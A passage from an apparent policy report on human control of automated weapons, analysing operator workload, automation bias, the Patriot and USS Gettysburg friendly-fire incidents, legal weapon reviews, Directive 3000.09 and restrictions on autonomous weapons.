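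| Form of control | Time | Attention | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each attack | Enough to examine every target | In bursts, whenever a request arrives | What the target is and who is near it |
| Supervision with a veto | Enough to notice an error, decide and send a stop command | Constant, though usually nothing happens | How the weapon normally behaves and when to doubt it |
| Prior control | Hours or days before the mission, none during the attack | During planning | How events may unfold and how the weapon will respond |

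The most important difference between requiring an operator's approval and giving the operator only a veto is what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator is distracted or the link drops, a drone that needs approval holds its fire, but one that needs no approval and can only be vetoed will attack. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the system has both kinds of mode. In semi-automatic mode it won't fire until an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it.

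Approving every attack takes more people than it may seem. If each drone sends a request every ten minutes on average, and an operator needs 30 seconds to examine one, then 20 drones would fill all of the operator's time. A queue forms well before that, because requests arrive at irregular intervals. A standard formula for random arrivals and variable review times gives the average wait for an answer, including the review itself:

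T = s / (1 − u)

Here s is the average review time and u is the share of the operator's time that reviews take up. With ten drones, u is 0.5 and the average wait is one minute. With 18, u is 0.9 and the average wait is five minutes, long enough for a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour to go five kilometres. An operator who falls behind will be tempted to approve requests without looking at them properly.

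A weapon can also switch between forms of control. Gopal Ramchurn told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee that researchers distinguish five or even nine levels of autonomy. Depending on the risk, a machine might ask for permission, act and then report, or act without reporting. Switching saves the operator's attention for dangerous cases, but only if the danger is judged reliably.

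### Complacency, bias and boredom

Christopher Cocksworth, the bishop who chaired that hearing, admitted that he sometimes followed his satnav although he suspected it was wrong, and sometimes ignored it because he had decided it was always wrong. Weapon operators make both mistakes too.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. Complacency is checking less after a long run of success, and loss of vigilance is fading attention during a long, quiet watch. These problems need different remedies. Shorter shifts help a bored operator, but a rested and attentive one may still believe the screen over other evidence.

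Ramchurn described how these problems combine for drone pilots, who get tired and let the machine handle low-risk situations, then are unprepared when a high-risk one suddenly arises. When the American general Michael Vane asked Hawley's laboratory about Patriot crews in 2004, he described the same problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

Complacency is partly a reasonable response to experience. If a system is right 999 times in 1,000 and a crew handles 50 engagements a month, the crew has a 55% chance of seeing no errors in a year. After such a year, the crew's own experience would give it no reason to keep checking.

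This makes the operator a weaker safeguard than a test may suggest. An operator who examines pictures carefully might catch 90% of a drone's mistakes. If the same operator examines only three requests in ten carefully and approves the rest at a glance, the share caught falls to 27%. Testers who watch the operator will probably record a figure closer to 90%.

Ignoring a sound system can also mean missing real targets. Suppose a drone wrongly flags 5% of non-targets, and an operator working alone would wrongly approve 20% of them. If an attack requires both the drone's flag and the operator's approval, and their errors are independent, only 1% of non-targets are attacked. If the operator copies the drone, the errors are not independent and that figure rises towards 5%. But if the drone finds 95% of real targets and the operator approves 80% of those, only 76% are attacked. Hawley also warns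 that crews who supervise too closely during a mass missile attack could be overwhelmed.

### Experiments on trust in advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied how knowledge of AI affects these errors. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most.

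The participants were ordinary adults, not air defence crews, and the experiment compared people who already differed in knowledge instead of teaching them about AI. It therefore cannot prove that a short course on AI would make soldiers too trusting, but it is a good reason to test crews after such a course instead of assuming that the course helped.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested how people respond to a robot's advice about whether to kill. Participants in a simulation had to tell enemies from civilians in images shown too briefly for them to be certain. The robot then gave random advice. When the robot's advice contradicted their choice, participants changed their minds most of the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

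The task made the robot's advice hard to resist, because participants had only a fleeting memory to check it against. Real operators usually have more evidence and some training. However, the crews who operated Patriots in 2003 had little time and incomplete information, and their training had taught them to trust the machine.

### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

Late on 22 March 2003, Greenwich time, an American Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The fullest official account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry.

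The causes arose long before the flight. The Patriot's computer used an object's flight path, among other criteria, to decide whether it was an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of these missiles in the world. The inquiry concluded that they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

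The battery also lacked most of its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States. It could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so its crew did not have the wider picture of nearby aircraft. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked on its own, not that the missile chose its target.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might still have saved the Tornado. It sends a radio signal to an aircraft, and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. Coalition aircraft used two codes, the unencrypted Mode 1 and the encrypted Mode 4. The battery had never loaded the Mode 1 codes. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply. Ground staff had checked the Tornado's IFF before the engines started, and the cockpit gave no warning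 when it failed.

As the Tornado began its descent, its path met the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the symbol for one appeared on the Patriot crew's screen, coming straight at them. They sent an IFF signal and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, three minutes passed between the Tornado's classification and its destruction. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

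US Central Command also concluded that the crew had followed their rules for self-defence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry found fault with the rules and the training. Instructors had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but had not concentrated on recognising false alarms.

The missing reply was much weaker evidence of an enemy than it seemed. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. If only 1% of friendly aircraft had a faulty IFF, about 40 would have failed to reply for every enemy missile, so an object that did not reply would have been about 40 times as likely to be a friendly aircraft as an enemy missile. The rest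 of the evidence had to come from the flight path, and the criteria for judging it were too broad.

The board wrote that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as many exercises had already shown, and that it was puzzled by the lack of resolve to fix it. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the share of aircraft positively identified in past exercises and tests "remains too low".

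### An order to get ready

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept Patriot launchers on standby so that someone could check again before launching a missile. This safeguard failed on 2 April, when a false missile track led to the shootdown of the American F/A-18.

Hawley traces the launch to an order from the tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion level: "Bring your launchers to ready." The director did not know, or forgot in the rush, that the batteries were still in automatic mode. With the launchers on standby, the automatic system needed approval to fire, but preparing a launcher meant giving that approval.

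The interceptor had no ballistic missile to hit, and Hawley's explanation is that its seeker, which switches on near the expected target, found the F/A-18 instead. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the evidence looked clear only in hindsight and the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. If an army reprimands the last person in the chain, it may also leave the confusing switch unchanged.

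Air Force commanders then went to the other extreme and barred Patriots from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so in practice the order put the Patriots out of action. Luckily, there were no more missiles to intercept.

### How the Army came to trust the Patriot

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%. With so few engagements, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%.

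The Patriot mistakenly engaged friendly aircraft twice in 41,000 friendly flights, or about once in 20,000. Those two errors still made up nearly a fifth of its engagements because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. The crews also had some reason to trust the system, since the Defense Science Board judged eight of its nine missile interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful.

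Hawley traces the errors first to the origin of the automatic mode, which engineers had adapted from Safeguard, a system for countering the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. The Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where classification errors are more likely. When the Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, it advised against using automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Scud missiles left too little time for manual control, and the Army emerged from the war with great confidence in automatic fire.

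Operational tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operators' training did not reflect this. Hawley describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Units practised routine drills until they could do them well, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's own board of inquiry called the system too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

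Designers had also left operators with whatever the software could not do, without checking whether people could do it. *Machine Failing* describes a similar case at sea. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with an oil tanker and ten sailors died. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to the navigation software. The Navy's review criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on experienced operators.

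Hawley warned about the Patriot's automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he has some stake in this account. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board, which both had other evidence, also found that crews had learned to trust the system too readily.

### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets from its own carrier group in the Red Sea. It destroyed one, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The Navy published a heavily redacted investigation a year later.

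The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the Gettysburg, which was responsible for the group's air defence, had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier and took no part in planning that day's raid on the Houthis in Yemen. The ship's IFF and Link 16, a network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, should have identified friendly aircraft, but both had been failing for weeks.

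Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reconstructs the evening from the investigation. Link 16 was down from about six until just after nine. The Houthis responded to the raid sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some strike aircraft to defend the ships, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain. As aircraft returned to the carrier, some radio messages went unanswered, and observers on the cruiser came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed.

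Other sensors were little help. The War Zone reports that the Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the attack. A radar aircraft overhead also had problems. The cruiser's system marked the two Super Hornets as "unknown" instead of friendly, and the crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The sailors on watch did not know the IFF was not working.

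The captain decided to fire, and the cruiser launched two missiles about a minute apart. The crew of the first jet thought the missile was heading for a drone until it turned towards them. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The cruiser had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us", but the officer running the carrier group's watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

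Investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available. They also found sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the attack but did not speak up forcefully, as Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) adds that the crew relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

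U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy's short summary, blames poor joint training and a lack of cohesion but does not mention the faulty equipment. That omission is serious because the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, according to a Navy officer who spoke to The War Zone. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the Gettysburg's combat system, and started 15 training initiatives.

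The human in the loop on the Gettysburg was the captain, a senior officer with a trained team. The captain's approval added little protection because the captain depended on the same faulty picture as everyone else. The Navy had adopted high-reliability practices on Aegis ships like the Gettysburg after the Vincennes disaster, so an organisation can lose such habits or fail to apply them under pressure. The redactions make it hard to judge how much the Aegis software contributed to the false identification.

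### Friendly fire in 2026

Friendly fire has continued in the war with Iran, but the best-known cases of 2026 do not clearly involve automated air defence. In March, three American F-15E fighters came down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* reports that US Central Command blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses". Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification* cites a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter jet fired the missiles, although Central Command's wording suggests a missile battery.

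On 4 December an American aircraft brought down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected safely. The investigation is still open, but Pitas and Lang (2026), in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*, report a preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting". The Pentagon now uses this phrase instead of "friendly fire", according to Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*. Both cases are a reminder that crews of piloted aircraft also misidentify friendly forces.

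### Showing the crew what has stopped working

Van Diggelen's proposed alerts for uncertainty are of limited use with recognisers that stay confident when they are wrong. A simpler display would show which sensors and identification systems are working. The accidents are good evidence for this, because the Gettysburg's watch did not know that the ship's IFF had failed, and the Tornado's crew did not know that theirs had. After the Tornado inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure and a check with air controllers after every take-off, neither of which requires a machine to estimate its own confidence.

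A display can also show the evidence separately from the conclusion. The Patriot crew saw a symbol that meant "anti-radiation missile". A list of the evidence would have shown them a descent towards the battery, no reply in Mode 4 and no Mode 1 codes loaded, and so that they had never carried out one of the two identity checks. The list would have to be short, since they had only a minute.

Controls need the same care. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* finds that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots, and recommends consistent design, especially for systems that will receive upgrades. The Patriot's "ready" setting is an example of what to avoid, because it prepared a launcher in one mode and fired it in another. A reviewer can look for such settings by asking ordinary operators what each control will do in each mode.

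### Practising with false targets

Operators who never see the machine fail in training have little reason to expect it to fail in combat. The Defense Science Board therefore recommended exercises with confusing situations and surprises. Instructors could secretly insert a false missile track or switch off an identification system. If a crew practises 20 engagements a week and one in 20 is false, it will see about 50 false targets a year, far more than a fairly reliable system would produce in service.

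Too many false targets in training could teach crews to hesitate when a missile is real. Instructors should count both the false tracks that crews attack and the real ones they ignore. A crew that rejects every false track but ignores two out of ten real missiles may have learned only to distrust the machine.

The Army made some of these changes after 2003. It added incidents like the two shootdowns to its training and taught operators to question the Patriot's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the training had not become much longer and that similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script. He gave no error rates, so it is unclear how much the new training helped.

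Hawley also doubts that simulators can fully prepare people for extreme situations, when their intervention matters most. That is a reason to vary the exercises and not to treat passing a fixed set of drills as proof of skill. Hawley calls crews that have learned only the routine "brittle", like the software they supervise.

### Staffing and independent checks

Armies tend to move people before they become experts. Hawley complains that Patriot operators do not stay in hands-on roles long enough to become proficient. A more automated system often needs more skilled operators, because they have to understand the software well enough to know when it is wrong. Commanders make the problem worse when they assume that automation reduces the need for skill.

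*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* treats judgement as a resource that can run out. On that view, an operator who has approved 200 obvious targets may then misjudge a doubtful one. The weapon's rules should settle the simple cases, and commanders should have enough staff to judge the rest. In the earlier example, cutting the number of drones per operator from 18 to 10 reduced the average wait from five minutes to one, although each operator still spent half the time reviewing requests.

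Adding a second person helps only if that person has different information. Two sailors looking at the same "unknown" symbol will tend to make the same mistake. Someone on the Gettysburg with a reliable list of the aircraft still to land could have challenged the belief that they had all landed. The second person also needs the authority to interrupt a captain, and practice in doing so.

### When to believe the machine

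Van Diggelen's aim is calibrated trust, in which operators know what a machine can and cannot do. A simple calculation shows why a general instruction to trust or doubt it will not work. Suppose a machine identifies objects correctly 95% of the time in clear weather, an operator does so 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. With only two possible answers, the machine is right in about 83% of their disagreements:

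0.95 × 0.20 / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 0.83

In haze, the machine's accuracy might fall to 60% while the operator's stays at 80%. The machine would then be right in only 27% of disagreements, and an operator who learned in clear weather to defer to it would make the wrong choice in the other 73%.

Hawley likewise argues that crews should build trust gradually, from experience, and separately for each situation. To do this, they need to see results from each set of conditions, and they have to start again after an update that changes the machine's errors. Even well-calibrated trust is not enough to decide whether to attack, because wrongly attacking and wrongly holding fire are rarely equally bad. If wrongly attacking a vehicle would kill a family and sparing it would do little harm, the operator should hold fire even when the machine is probably right.

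### Supervision at machine speed

Critics argue that human supervisors often supervise in name only. Ramchurn told the Lords that it was irresponsible to ask people to make decisions alongside machines that act in less than a second. American policy has long required "positive human control" over automated air defences, but nobody has clearly defined the term. Hawley says it can amount to little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station". He concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

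*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* agrees that putting a person in or on the loop does not guarantee that the person can intervene. Another machine could take over some of the supervision, since it would not get tired, but it would lack a person's ability to notice something important that its rules don't cover.

Lack of time contributed less to the accidents above than this objection suggests. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and investigators thought the Gettysburg's crew had enough time. Both crews lacked accurate information, relevant training and a habit of questioning what their screens showed. More people or better displays might have saved both aircraft. The objection is much stronger for a mass missile attack, where Hawley accepts that automatic fire is clearly necessary.

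A reviewer can measure how reliably operators veto wrong attacks. Testers could plant 20 wrong attacks in a long exercise with ordinary crews, without telling the crews when to expect one, and count how many the crews stop in time. If the crews stop six, their veto works about 30% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 12% to 54%. The reviewer should then assume that most wrong attacks will go ahead, regardless of the human supervision described in the manual.

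### Moving control earlier

Van Diggelen proposes to address the problem of speed through prior control, in which the human draws up a kind of contract with the machine by considering what might happen and specifying what the machine must do in each case. Van Diggelen also argues on moral grounds that a machine should not make a decision that affects human values or may have legal consequences unless a person has planned for it in advance.

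Armies already direct people through mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of an operation and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to extend this to machines, because they think "meaningful human control" implies micromanagement and becomes impractical as robots grow more autonomous. They are less sure that every principle of mission command applies to machines, and answer "yes and no" for several.

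A soldier who meets something unexpected can consider what the commander would want, but a drone can only apply its instructions, and nobody can write instructions for every case. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the link works or people are nearby, already produce 1,024 combinations. It is safer to list the few combinations in which the drone may attack and have it hold fire in all the others. This suits a weapon that hunts vehicles on a road better than one that defends a base, where holding fire may let a missile through.

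Prior control also depends on the machine recognising its situation. An instruction to spare people on foot does nothing if the drone cannot detect them. Limits on place and time do not have this weakness. Baroness Hodgson, a member of the committee, pointed out that a commander may want to make further decisions once events have begun. Short missions help with this too, since the commander can revise the rules before each launch.

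The Tornado accident shows that prior control can fail even though it gives planners more time to think. Before the battle, people had decided which flight paths counted as an attack and when a crew could fire in self-defence. But they left the Patriot with criteria for missiles from around the world and gave its crew rules that did not protect a friendly aircraft. The crew had a minute to act and followed those decisions.

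It does make their decisions easier to test. Engineers could have run recordings of ordinary coalition landings through the Patriot's criteria and counted how many were classified as missiles. They would have needed many recordings, because even if none of 3,000 landings had triggered the criteria, the true rate could still have been almost one in 1,000, or about 41 false classifications in 41,000 flights. But a single match with a normal descent would have exposed the fault before anyone fired.

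Planners can also protect aircraft without changing the weapon. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors, and the British inquiry thought the Tornado might have flown a different route if the people who wrote its landing procedures had considered where the Patriots were. Such rules have to reach every unit, including units whose radios have not yet arrived.

Some of these controls are difficult to add once an army owns the weapon. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which calls for certification before the Pentagon awards contracts, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" by the time a system reaches the field. This claim is too strong for training, staffing and flight corridors, which the Army and Navy changed or could have changed after their accidents. It fits the Patriot's automatic mode much better, because the mode's designers gave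 operators few points at which to intervene.

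## Approving, restricting or withdrawing a weapon

A test report gives failure rates and margins of error, but an official still has to decide whether soldiers may use the weapon, and where. The answer often differs between situations. Suppose the drone that searches a road has assessed 2,995 non-target vehicles on open roads in daylight and 299 in villages without choosing to attack any. At 95% confidence, its error rate is below 0.1% on open roads and below 1% in villages. The tests set no upper limit on its error rate at night, because nobody has tested it then. If each mission passes 50 non-target vehicles, the results are compatible with as many as one wrong engagement every 20 missions on open roads and one every two missions in villages.

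The official could approve the drone for open roads in daylight, require a person to approve each attack in villages, and refuse night use until testers have tried the drone at night. The village results do not show that the drone performs badly there, and more trials might bring the bound down to 0.1%. But villagers would bear the risk in the meantime, so the army should have to supply the evidence first.

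### The legal review

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to review every new weapon and determine whether its use would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined the protocol, but Pentagon policy also requires legal reviews. The protocol does not set a procedure for these reviews, and states rarely publish their findings.

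The lawyer first checks whether a treaty bans the weapon, as one treaty bans anti-personnel mines. The lawyer then asks whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering and whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that users cannot aim it at a specific military target or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. The review covers the weapon's normal, expected use, because people can misuse almost any weapon.

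Answering these questions for a rifle takes few statistics, because the soldier chooses the target. In an autonomous weapon, software makes part of that choice, so the lawyer needs to know how well it chooses. The file should define a failure and give the number of trials and failures in each set of conditions, along with the software version and the crew's training. If the weapon's approval depends on a human veto, the file should also give the share of wrong attacks that ordinary operators stop in time.

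The law sets no acceptable error rate, so the lawyer has to judge whether users can still direct the weapon at military targets if its error rate may be 1%. The lawyer cannot settle in advance whether a particular attack would cause excessive civilian harm, so the commander has to weigh that before launch.

A weapon can pass such a review too easily, because nearly every weapon is lawful somewhere. Even a drone that mistakes half of all tractors for tanks could be lawful in a desert with no tractors. A finding that the drone is lawful is therefore of little use to a commander without the list of conditions attached to it. The army has to turn those conditions into mission rules and make sure crews receive them.

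A weapon can be lawful but unreliable. A drone that never attacks the wrong vehicle but misses 80% of enemy tanks raises few legal problems, yet soldiers who rely on it may die. Someone other than the lawyer who reviews the weapon has to decide whether it works well enough.

### When a review goes out of date

If a review takes three months and developers retrain the recogniser every six weeks, the weapon will be two versions newer when the review ends. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft of possible international rules from the UN's group of governmental experts, would have states review any modification with "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. That is sensible, but nobody can know whether a change has a significant impact without testing it.

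Engineers can do a quick first check by running the old and new versions on the same recordings. Suppose the old version would have attacked eight of 10,000 recorded non-target vehicles and the new version nine. If only two vehicles appear in both groups, the new version makes seven mistakes that the old one did not, even though the total rose by only one. The crew's experience of which vehicles the drone mistakes for targets would then be mostly out of date. The number of new mistakes is therefore a better trigger for a review than the change in the total.

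A lawyer could also approve a range of future versions in advance. Any retrained model that passed a fixed set of tests could enter service with the same targets, area and number of missiles, and anything else would go back for review. This would save time, but the approach depends heavily on the quality of the tests.

A new region, a new type of target, longer missions or a new enemy tactic should prompt a new review even without a software update, because any of these can make the old evidence irrelevant. The Patriot's long deployment against missiles at Dhahran in 1991 should have prompted one. A failure that the first review did not consider should also lead to a new review.

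The Pentagon is trying to make reviews faster, at least for weapons that shoot down drones. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* carries the announcement of an October 2026 memorandum. Under the memorandum, lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. The armed services will not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials must give written reasons for refusing a request, but the announcement doesn't mention a similar requirement for approvals. Vincent (2026) reported a corrected version in November in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

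Delay is dangerous when drones are attacking a base, and ten days may be enough to read a good file. But ten days is too short to produce missing evidence, so it matters who decides that the information is complete. The announcement also does not make clear whether a retrained model counts as the same configuration. If it does, the weapon's errors could change without anybody repeating the safety review.

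### Directive 3000.09

The best-known approval procedure for autonomous weapons is in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current public text of Directive 3000.09. The directive is meant to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, and it bans no type of weapon. Its central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limitations. Lawfare likewise said the revision was meant to clarify the policy rather than change it substantially.

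A programme first has to work out whether its weapon needs senior approval. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend a crewed ship or a base against incoming missiles and similar objects. Most other autonomous weapons need senior approval twice.

Before formal development begins, a weapon needs a first approval from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They examine the design, the test plan and a preliminary legal review. The weapon must be designed to finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and to stop or ask the operator if it cannot.

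The second approval comes before the armed forces field the weapon. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official in the group, which now needs results as well as plans. Tests must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The crew needs proper training and controls it can understand, and the lawyers must have finished their review. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can waive any of these requirements except the legal review.

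After the main operational test, testers must check whether each further change has weakened the weapon's safety features. They also look for any new operating states, such as an extra search mode, and test the weapon in each one. A modified weapon needs new approval from senior officials if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved version.

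This is a thorough procedure, but the directive sets no failure rate or confidence level. A single figure for every weapon would make little sense, since a missile defence system and a drone that searches roads need different limits, but officials should at least record each programme's figure before the tests begin. The focus on operating states also suits conventional software better than learned recognisers, because a retrained model may make different mistakes even if its operating states are unchanged. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the directive contains no specific testing protocols for AI, though the Pentagon's separate test manual partly fills this gap.

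In June, President Trump ordered an update to the directive by 3 September, and CSIS reports that yearly reviews are to follow. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, citing The Washington Post, says the new version had not appeared by late September. The 2023 text therefore remains the public standard.

Yearly reviews could add tests designed for learned systems, or they could weaken the rules with little notice. NDTV reports that the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine warns that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A bill in Congress would write some of the directive's testing rules into law. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel has approved rules of its own. A law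 would be harder to change than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite by itself.

### Restrictions that make up for uncertainty

The UN group's December 2025 draft lists the usual restrictions on an autonomous weapon: the types of target, the duration and area of the mission, and the number of attacks. It also requires a way to deactivate the weapon in time. A simple estimate of wrong engagements shows how some of these work:

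W = v × t × f

Here v is the number of non-target vehicles the weapon encounters per hour, t is the length of the mission in hours, and f is the chance that the weapon misclassifies each one as a target. At 120 vehicles an hour and an error rate of 1%, a two-hour mission would produce 2.4 wrong engagements on average. Cutting the mission to 15 minutes reduces this to 0.3. Keeping it at two hours but moving it to a road with 20 vehicles an hour reduces the average to 0.4.

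Restricting the types of target can reduce errors that a better sensor cannot prevent. The ICRC wants to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts these with a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers but returns to civilian use before the strike. The bus's status changes while its appearance stays the same, whereas a tank remains a military object whoever drives it. The restriction would not prevent every error, since a tank's crew may be surrendering.

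A limit on area lets the commander check for civilians before launch, but the check soon goes out of date. A circle with a radius of two kilometres covers about 13 square kilometres. A car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour can cover five kilometres in five minutes, so by then cars from an area of about 154 square kilometres could be inside the circle. After half an hour, that area is about 3,200 square kilometres. A small area therefore protects people on a busy road only if the mission is also short.

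A limit on the number of attacks caps the number of wrong attacks even if the estimated error rate is completely inaccurate. A drone with one missile can make at most one wrong attack, although that attack may kill many people. Reviewers should value this limit most when they suspect that the tests have missed something.

Being able to deactivate a weapon limits how long it can operate with a fault. If a faulty drone carries eight missiles and fires one every two minutes, an operator who stops it five minutes after the first launch prevents five of the eight attacks. To do so, the operator must have noticed the fault and have a working link to the drone. The UN draft also mentions self-deactivation and self-destruction. A timer that blocks the firing circuit needs neither a link nor an alert operator, but it will not stop an attack that comes before the time runs out.

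### How the restrictions work on Phalanx

Phalanx, the gun that defends warships against missiles at close range, combines nearly all of these restrictions. Its radar searches for fast objects on a course towards the ship, and its computer calculates whether one is likely to hit it. Most civilian objects, such as fishing boats, do not approach a ship at hundreds of metres a second, so the target profile excludes them without the system having to recognise them.

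The gun's effective range is only a kilometre or two. The crew can switch it on when an attack seems likely and off afterwards, and because the crew is on board, the gun does not depend on a radio link. The magazine holds about 1,550 rounds, enough for roughly 20 seconds of continuous fire at 4,500 rounds a minute before sailors have to reload.

Phalanx has nevertheless hit friendly forces. In February 1991 the gun on the American frigate USS Jarrett fired at chaff, metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse an incoming missile, and some rounds hit the Missouri. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American A-6 aircraft that was towing a practice target, and both crew members ejected safely. The restrictions kept both accidents small but did not prevent them, because a friendly ship or aircraft was inside the short range where the gun could do damage.

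A gun assessed for use at sea needs a new assessment for use on land, because its effects would differ even if the recognition software stayed the same. Rounds that miss at sea usually fall into water, but around a base they may fall on houses, so the land version uses rounds that destroy themselves in flight.

### Withdrawing a weapon

Evidence against a weapon can build up much faster than evidence for it. Testers need 2,995 faultless trials to show an error rate below 0.1%. But if the drone then wrongly engages two of the first 100 non-target vehicles it encounters in service, the army should suspend it and investigate without waiting for another thousand encounters. A drone with a true error rate of 0.1% would produce a result that bad only about once in 200 times.

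Commanders can withdraw a weapon partially, by banning one software version or its use in one condition, such as haze. A complete withdrawal may put people at risk if the weapon protects them, as when commanders effectively took the Patriots out of action in 2003. Approvals can also have an expiry date, which the counter-drone memorandum allows when tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable. When the approval expires, somebody has to review the weapon's record and decide again.

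All this depends on someone collecting the record. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review, published in October 2026, in which the GAO questioned officials from ten Pentagon AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, although Pentagon guidelines encourage it. Six had identified risks in operational use. The office that helps staff apply the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

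Some of the projects were at an early stage, so the monitoring plans may still come. GAO also chose only ten of more than 300 projects. Even if it had chosen them at random, the true share of officials who did not know could be from 7% to 65%. Still, an official who approves a weapon without knowing whether anyone will monitor it has no reliable way to find out when to withdraw it.

### The Red Cross case for a ban

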